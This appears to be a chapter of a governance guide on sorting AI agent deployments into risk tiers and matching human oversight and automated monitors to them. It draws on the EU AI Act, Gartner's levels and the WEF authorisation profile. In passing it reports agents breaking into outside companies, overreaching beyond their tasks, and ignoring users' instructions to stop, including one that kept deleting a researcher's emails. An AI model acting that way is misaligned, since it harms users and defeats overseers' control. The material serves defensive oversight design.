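The AI Act's employment category includes filtering CVs and evaluating candidates, as McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes. Having a recruiter make the final decision doesn't change the hiring agent's status. An agent that only converted CVs to a standard format might qualify for an exception, but the hiring agent scores candidates. The exceptions also never apply to systems that profile individuals, and scoring people on their work history is probably profiling.

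The Act doesn't list the filing agent's use as high-risk, so the high-risk duties don't apply to it. That would still be true if the retailer gave it access to ten times as many files.

Sorting agents by use makes sense because an agent with few powers can still seriously affect people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a hiring agent ranks their applications, and the recruiter reads only the top 50. The agent has no authority to reject anyone, but the other 950 people lose their chance without a person reading their application. The agent would get a low autonomy rating, which would not reflect this effect.

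Sorting agents by use is also easier for a provider before a sale, when the provider doesn't yet know what permissions each customer will grant. It also prevents a company from escaping the rules by adding a clerk who approves everything.

The argument for sorting agents by their properties is that an agent with a harmless purpose can still do harm. OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they broke into Hugging Face, so it would have been hard to predict from their assigned purpose what they would do to an outside company. Similarly, the filing agent could delete the only record of a supplier's promise, and people might not notice until the backups had expired. Properties also help people choose specific controls. The filing agent needs a deletion limit because it can permanently delete files, and someone who knew only that its job was "filing" wouldn't know to set one.

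Someone who favours sorting by use could answer that lost files would mostly harm the retailer, not the public. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it can reasonably leave ordinary business losses to the company. This answer is fairly convincing if the shared drive holds old product descriptions, but less so if it contains staff complaints or customers' safety reports, which other people may depend on.

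Combining the principles seems better for the retailer's own tiers, as long as the retailer keeps the two ratings separate rather than averaging them. It can then see that the hiring agent needs checks for unfair scoring and that the filing agent needs a way to restore deleted files. Keeping deleted files for a year would greatly reduce the filing agent's risk, but no similar measure would help an applicant who had already lost the job.

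Combining use and autonomy in law is difficult because the provider knows the intended use at the time of sale, but only the deployer knows the final settings. The AI Act partly deals with this by considering use first and autonomy later, under Article 14. The Commission must also consider autonomy and reversibility, among other criteria, before it adds a use to Annex III. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding general file management would require new legislation.

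## Matching oversight to the risk tier

Under proportionate oversight, the supervision and controls on a deployment get stronger as its risk rises. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, but a company can do it for all of its agents. The case for doing so rests on four claims:

- People have limited time to review what agents do.
- Some deployments could do much more harm than others.
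- A deployment's profile shows which ones these are before anything goes wrong.
- Stronger oversight reduces the harm.

If all four are true, a company can prevent more harm by moving review time from its safer deployments to its riskier ones. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and cost £32 each, 1% of supplier deals are wrong and cost £12,800 each, and a careful reviewer stops 80% of the mistakes. In an hour, a clerk who checks 30 refunds prevents an average loss of about £8, while a buyer who checks two deals prevents about £205.

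Few people would dispute that deployments differ in risk, since some can pay out thousands of pounds and others can only write drafts. The other three claims need more support.

### How many actions people can review

At a busy time of year, the refund agent in deployment (a) might draft 1,500 refunds a day. If a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, the checks take 50 hours, which requires more than six reviewers working eight hours each. If the retailer has only two clerks, they have about 38 seconds for each refund, roughly a third of the time they need.

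AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people review about 50 of them, or about one in 2,000.

*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech start-up with coding agents. Merged code changes rose from 45 to 129 a week, and the median time from opening a change to merging it rose from 1 hour to nearly 22 hours. Other things changed at the company in the same period, so review may not explain the whole delay.

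*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk tier. If the queue exceeds that limit, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. With a daily limit of 200 reviews per clerk, the retailer's two clerks could approve 400 refunds a day, and the other 1,100 would wait. The shortage of clerks would then cause a visible backlog instead of careless approvals, which managers may not notice.

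### What a profile can miss

A low tier is a prediction that can be wrong. The profile may be out of date, or the agent may do something nobody expected, as in the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents.

Risk can also come from a combination of actions, such as a change of bank details followed by a refund. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information people need to judge it.

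This is the main argument for a baseline, meaning a set of controls that every agent gets, even in the lowest tier. A reasonable baseline would be:

- a named owner
- a separate identity, with only the permissions the agent needs
- a log of the agent's actions
- basic tests before use
- a way to switch the agent off, which someone has tried

A company sets most of these up once per agent or once per platform, so they take little of the reviewers' time. They also reduce the harm from putting an agent in the wrong tier, because if a supposedly low-risk agent misbehaves, staff can stop it and find out what it did.

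Heavy minimum requirements for every agent could backfire. If an agent that summarises documents needs the same paperwork as one that pays suppliers, employees may build their own agents without telling anyone.

### Gartner's four levels

The consultancy Gartner published a scheme in May 2026 that starts from a baseline and adds controls as agents become more autonomous. IT-Online reports these levels:

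| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: observe | Read defined sources and show the results only to the person who asked | Limited data access, user authentication, usage logs, basic functional and security tests |
| 2: advise | Draft or recommend, while people review everything and carry it out | The Level 1 controls, tests of accuracy and quality, and training on when to rely on the agent |
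| 3: act with approval | Change data or send messages after a person approves each action | Strong security tests, a record of approvals, and a plan for incidents |
| 4: act autonomously | Act within set limits, while people review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, automatic cut-offs and clear ownership |

The consultancy Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. Even if this forecast comes true, it won't show that treating all agents alike caused the problems.

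Deployment (a) is at Level 2. Deployment (b) is at Level 4 for refunds of up to £50 and at Level 3 for larger ones. Like ARC's tiers, the levels don't reflect the amount at stake. The retailer could use the levels to choose the kinds of control and its own risk tiers to decide how strict those controls should be.

### Forms of oversight

There are four main forms of oversight, and one deployment can use several of them:

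| Form | Suitable profile | Example for the refund agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Rare actions that are costly or hard to undo | A clerk approves refunds above £50 | Reviewers may stop reading |
| Monitoring with power to stop | Long runs in which harm builds up gradually | A clerk watches the hourly total and can pause the agent | The clerk may notice too late |
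| Review afterwards | Frequent actions that are cheap and reversible | A clerk checks a random sample each morning | The mistake has already happened |
| Automatic limits | Any action that a clear rule can cover | The payment system blocks refunds above £50 | A rule can't judge unusual cases |

Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who supervise coding agents also plan the work with them. One decision about a plan can cover many later steps, and people seem to take it more seriously than a request to approve a single action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. The difference may arise because plans contain more to disagree with. The agent may not follow an approved plan,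 so the company still needs enforced limits.

Monitoring is only useful if the agent stops when someone tells it to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which intervention failed. In 25 of the 42 incidents involving less autonomous agents, the agent carried on or made things worse after the user objected. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes an agent that began deleting a safety researcher's emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. It kept going when she told it to stop. A typed instruction is therefore an unreliable way to stop an agent. Revoking the refund agent's access to the payment system is much more reliable, because it works even if the agent ignores instructions.

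Reviewing a sample afterwards can detect a persistent fault with little work. If 2% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 50, which takes a clerk 100 minutes to check, has a 64% chance of including at least one mistake (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). After five such samples, the chance is over 99%. But the clerk would still miss most individual mistakes, since the sample covers only 50 of the 1,500 refunds each day.

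### How well people review agents' actions

The claim that stronger oversight reduces harm is least certain when oversight means asking people for more approvals.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment, where they had to approve or reject an agent's actions. Partway through each session, one request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

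Anthropic used the results to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and employees might be more careful with their company's systems. Still, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands that were clearly dangerous.

People did better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. They had far fewer requests to read than Anthropic's testers, and the requests were in plain language. More than a third of the actions were also overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. Mistaken refunds are rare too, so a clerk's job is probably more like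 the testers' in this respect.

Participants found overreach especially hard to refuse when it looked helpful. Of those asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport, although the task didn't call for it, while 35% let it read recent bank transactions.

Yan also tested standing rules. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added some people to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that the retailer should, where it can, write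 rules that decide a case without asking, such as "never change bank details".

Evidence from everyday work is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Over time, 52% approved a larger share of the code and 28% approved a smaller share. Those who approved more may have become careless, or the code may have improved. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because of a backlog rather than closer reading.

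*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had turned off approval requests, so actions were approved automatically. In 31, including some of the 80, the requests didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. A clerk would have similar trouble with a request that gave only an order number and an amount, so the retailer should show the clerk the photograph, the policy and any recent changes to the account.

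### Advice that misleads the reviewer

Deployment (a) also risks automation bias, because the clerk sees the agent's recommendation before deciding. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and discount evidence against it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias among medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments made with AI advice (about 7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix a mistake. The ratio between these outcomes depends on how often the advice is wrong, so it might be quite different for refunds. The strength of automation bias also appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

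Findings about advice may not apply to agents that act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers often assume these findings apply but have rarely tested that assumption.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents also wears down the skills that supervisors need. It builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so become less prepared to take over. A clerk who has approved drafts for a year may have forgotten how to investigate a suspicious claim. The argument is plausible, but this is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots and older kinds of automation.

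The retailer could keep clerks in practice by having them decide some claims without seeing a draft. The World Economic Forum also recommends rotating the people who approve actions and giving them regular exercises with known answers.

Clerks may not notice that they have become less careful. In interviews and other early work with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that lapses in oversight often happened without the person noticing. The retailer therefore needs to keep planting wrong drafts instead of asking clerks how carefully they read. One small round isn't enough, because if clerks stop 16 of 20 planted drafts, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

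### When more approvals make things worse

Extra approvals could even let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a program that scores 125 actions by coding agents and sends the riskiest ones to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity of C reviews, then gets less reliable:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and n is the number of reviews so far. If C is 50, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th review but only 20% from the 90th onwards. Sending every action to this reviewer lets 39% of the dangerous ones through, but sending 72% of actions cuts that to 22%, because the reviewer is less tired when the dangerous ones arrive.

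The best rate depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan didn't fit to real people. A reviewer who never tired would do best by checking everything. Anthropic's testers got worse as sessions went on, but they missed most dangerous commands even at the start.

Oversight is stronger if it stops more harm, and a larger number of approvals doesn't show that it does. The retailer should therefore move a control to a riskier deployment only if tests show that it works, however strict it looks.

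### Letting software review the agent

Software can check every action without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers rejected only 6 that it missed, so combining the two would have blocked 943.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. This model sees those actions and the user's messages, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for approval. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

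The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At the retailer, a model could look for suspicious claims among the small refunds, while the payment system enforces the £50 limit and clerks handle larger claims. Clerks would then have more time for each decision, but the retailer would still have to test which suspicious claims the model misses.

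### The World Economic Forum's authorisation profile

A company also needs a record of what it has decided about each deployment. The World Economic Forum's playbook of May 2026 proposes one called the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). It has seven sections, which the retailer might fill in like this for deployment (b):

| Section | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: identity and scope | The agent's job and its boundaries | Refund damaged or late goods, and pass other claims to a clerk |
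| B: operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data and countries | Website refunds for UK customers, using order and payment records |
| C: authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Pay up to £50, and ask a clerk about larger claims |
| D: controls and enforcement | How systems enforce those permissions | The payment system blocks a £51 refund |
| E: evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required before release, and before any increase in authority | No serious mistakes in 300 varied claims |
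| F: monitoring, incidents and change log | What happens after release | Results of daily samples, near misses and model versions |
| G: sign-offs and re-authorisation | Who approved the deployment, and when they will review it | Head of customer service and risk manager, every three months |

The company completes the profile in stages. Before anyone builds the controls, the deployment's owner and the person who answers for its risk both approve the draft. Before release, the company has to show that:

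- the agent can't bypass the controls in normal operation
- it meets the test thresholds for its risk tier, with repeatable results that belong to the exact version going live
- monitoring works, and staff have practised escalating a problem
- staff can pause the agent, revoke its access and reverse its work

The owner and the risk owner then sign again, along with security or compliance staff if the tier requires it.

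A promotion gate is a condition that the agent must meet before it gets more authority. The Forum asks for updated test results, stable behaviour in live use and new sign-offs. It leaves the thresholds to each company, so a careless company could complete every section and still set its thresholds too low.

A long run of approvals isn't enough evidence to promote an agent. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping reviews under time pressure.

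The playbook offers no evidence that the ACAP reduces harm. The Forum lists lower operational and reputational risk among the outcomes it is "intended to deliver", but gives no data on incidents before and after companies adopted it. It is obvious how some parts, such as enforced limits, could prevent losses, but less clear that the full record prevents more harm than a shorter one. A large company could test the ACAP by introducing it in some departments before others and comparing their losses.

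Zeltser proposes a shorter record, with one row per workflow. It covers the agent's autonomy, the accountable person, the point at which someone can approve or reverse an action, the remaining risk, and what would reopen the decision. Each row also has an expiry date. Adding one to the retailer's register would be useful, particularly if the agent automatically went back to drafting when nobody renewed its permission to pay.

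### Moving the refund agent from drafting to paying

The retailer now wants to move the refund agent from deployment (a) to deployment (b), so that clerks no longer have to approve small refunds. Under its own rules, this takes the agent from the low tier to the medium tier. It could make the change in five steps:

1. Collect evidence while the agent only drafts. Clerks decide 300 varied small claims without seeing the agent's drafts, then compare the results. This keeps the drafts from influencing them. If the agent makes no serious mistakes, its error rate on similar claims is probably below 1%.
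2. Build and test the limits. The payment system blocks refunds above £50 and stops the agent when it has spent a fixed allowance.
3. Practise stopping the agent. Staff revoke its access to payments and transfer its open claims to clerks.
4. Sign the new profile. The head of customer service signs as owner, and the risk manager accepts the remaining risk.
5. Start with an allowance of £2,000 a day. Clerks approve the remaining refunds as before.

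Refunds average £32, so the first allowance covers only about 60 of them and saves the clerks just two hours a day. If the results stay good for a month, the retailer could give the agent £7,000 at a time. The payment system would renew the allowance only after a clerk had checked a random sample of 20 refunds from the latest batch.

Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 daily claims are for £50 or less. At £32 each, they add up to £38,400, so the agent needs six allowances a day. The clerks' work then looks like this:

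| Task | Number of checks | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every refund, as in (a) | 1,500 | 50 hours |
| Approve only claims above £50, as in (b) | 300 | 10 hours |
| Check six samples of 20, as in (b) | 120 | 4 hours |

Deployment (b) therefore needs 14 hours of checking a day, which two clerks could manage. The agent can pay out at most £7,000 before someone checks its work, so the clerks should find a serious fault before losses reach £10,000, the threshold for the high tier. If a fault affected a fifth of refunds, a sample of 20 would include at least one affected refund about 99% of the time.

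Smaller faults are harder to catch. If 2% of refunds were wrong, each sample would have a one-in-three chance of including a mistake, and the day's six samples together would have a 91% chance. Most of the mistakes would still go through, costing up to £768 a day. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many mistakes the clerks would have caught in (a).

### What should reopen a classification

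The retailer's decision applies to the deployment that it tested. Several kinds of change should make it look again:

| Change | What may be different | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Accuracy, consistency, and when the agent asks for help | The standard test claims, before the update reaches customers |
| New tool | Authority and reversibility | Attempts to misuse the tool, alone and together with the others |
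| New memory | How often people are involved, and what data the agent keeps | Long runs, and leaks from one customer's case to another |
| New user group | The kinds of request, and who could suffer from a mistake | Task success on claims from that group |
| New boundary | Who else can affect the agent, and who controls them | Messages from outside agents, and agreements with their owners |
| Incident or near miss | Any part of the profile that turned out to be wrong | The cause, and the test that should have revealed it |

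Some changes need only a quick check. If the retailer rewords the agent's confirmation email, it can rerun the standard tests and log the change. If it lets the agent issue gift vouchers, it needs to update the agent's authority, set a new limit and get new sign-offs. Several small changes can also add up to a different deployment, so the regular review should compare the current profile with the one originally approved.

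Reducing an agent's authority should be quicker than widening it. If the refund agent pays 30 customers twice after the payment system times out, any clerk on duty should be able to withdraw its access to payments, which returns it to deployment (a) within minutes. The retailer can then fix the fault, add timeouts to the standard tests and ask the owner and risk manager to approve its access to payments again. In the meantime, it should check deployment (c), which uses the same payment tool and could also be paying customers twice.
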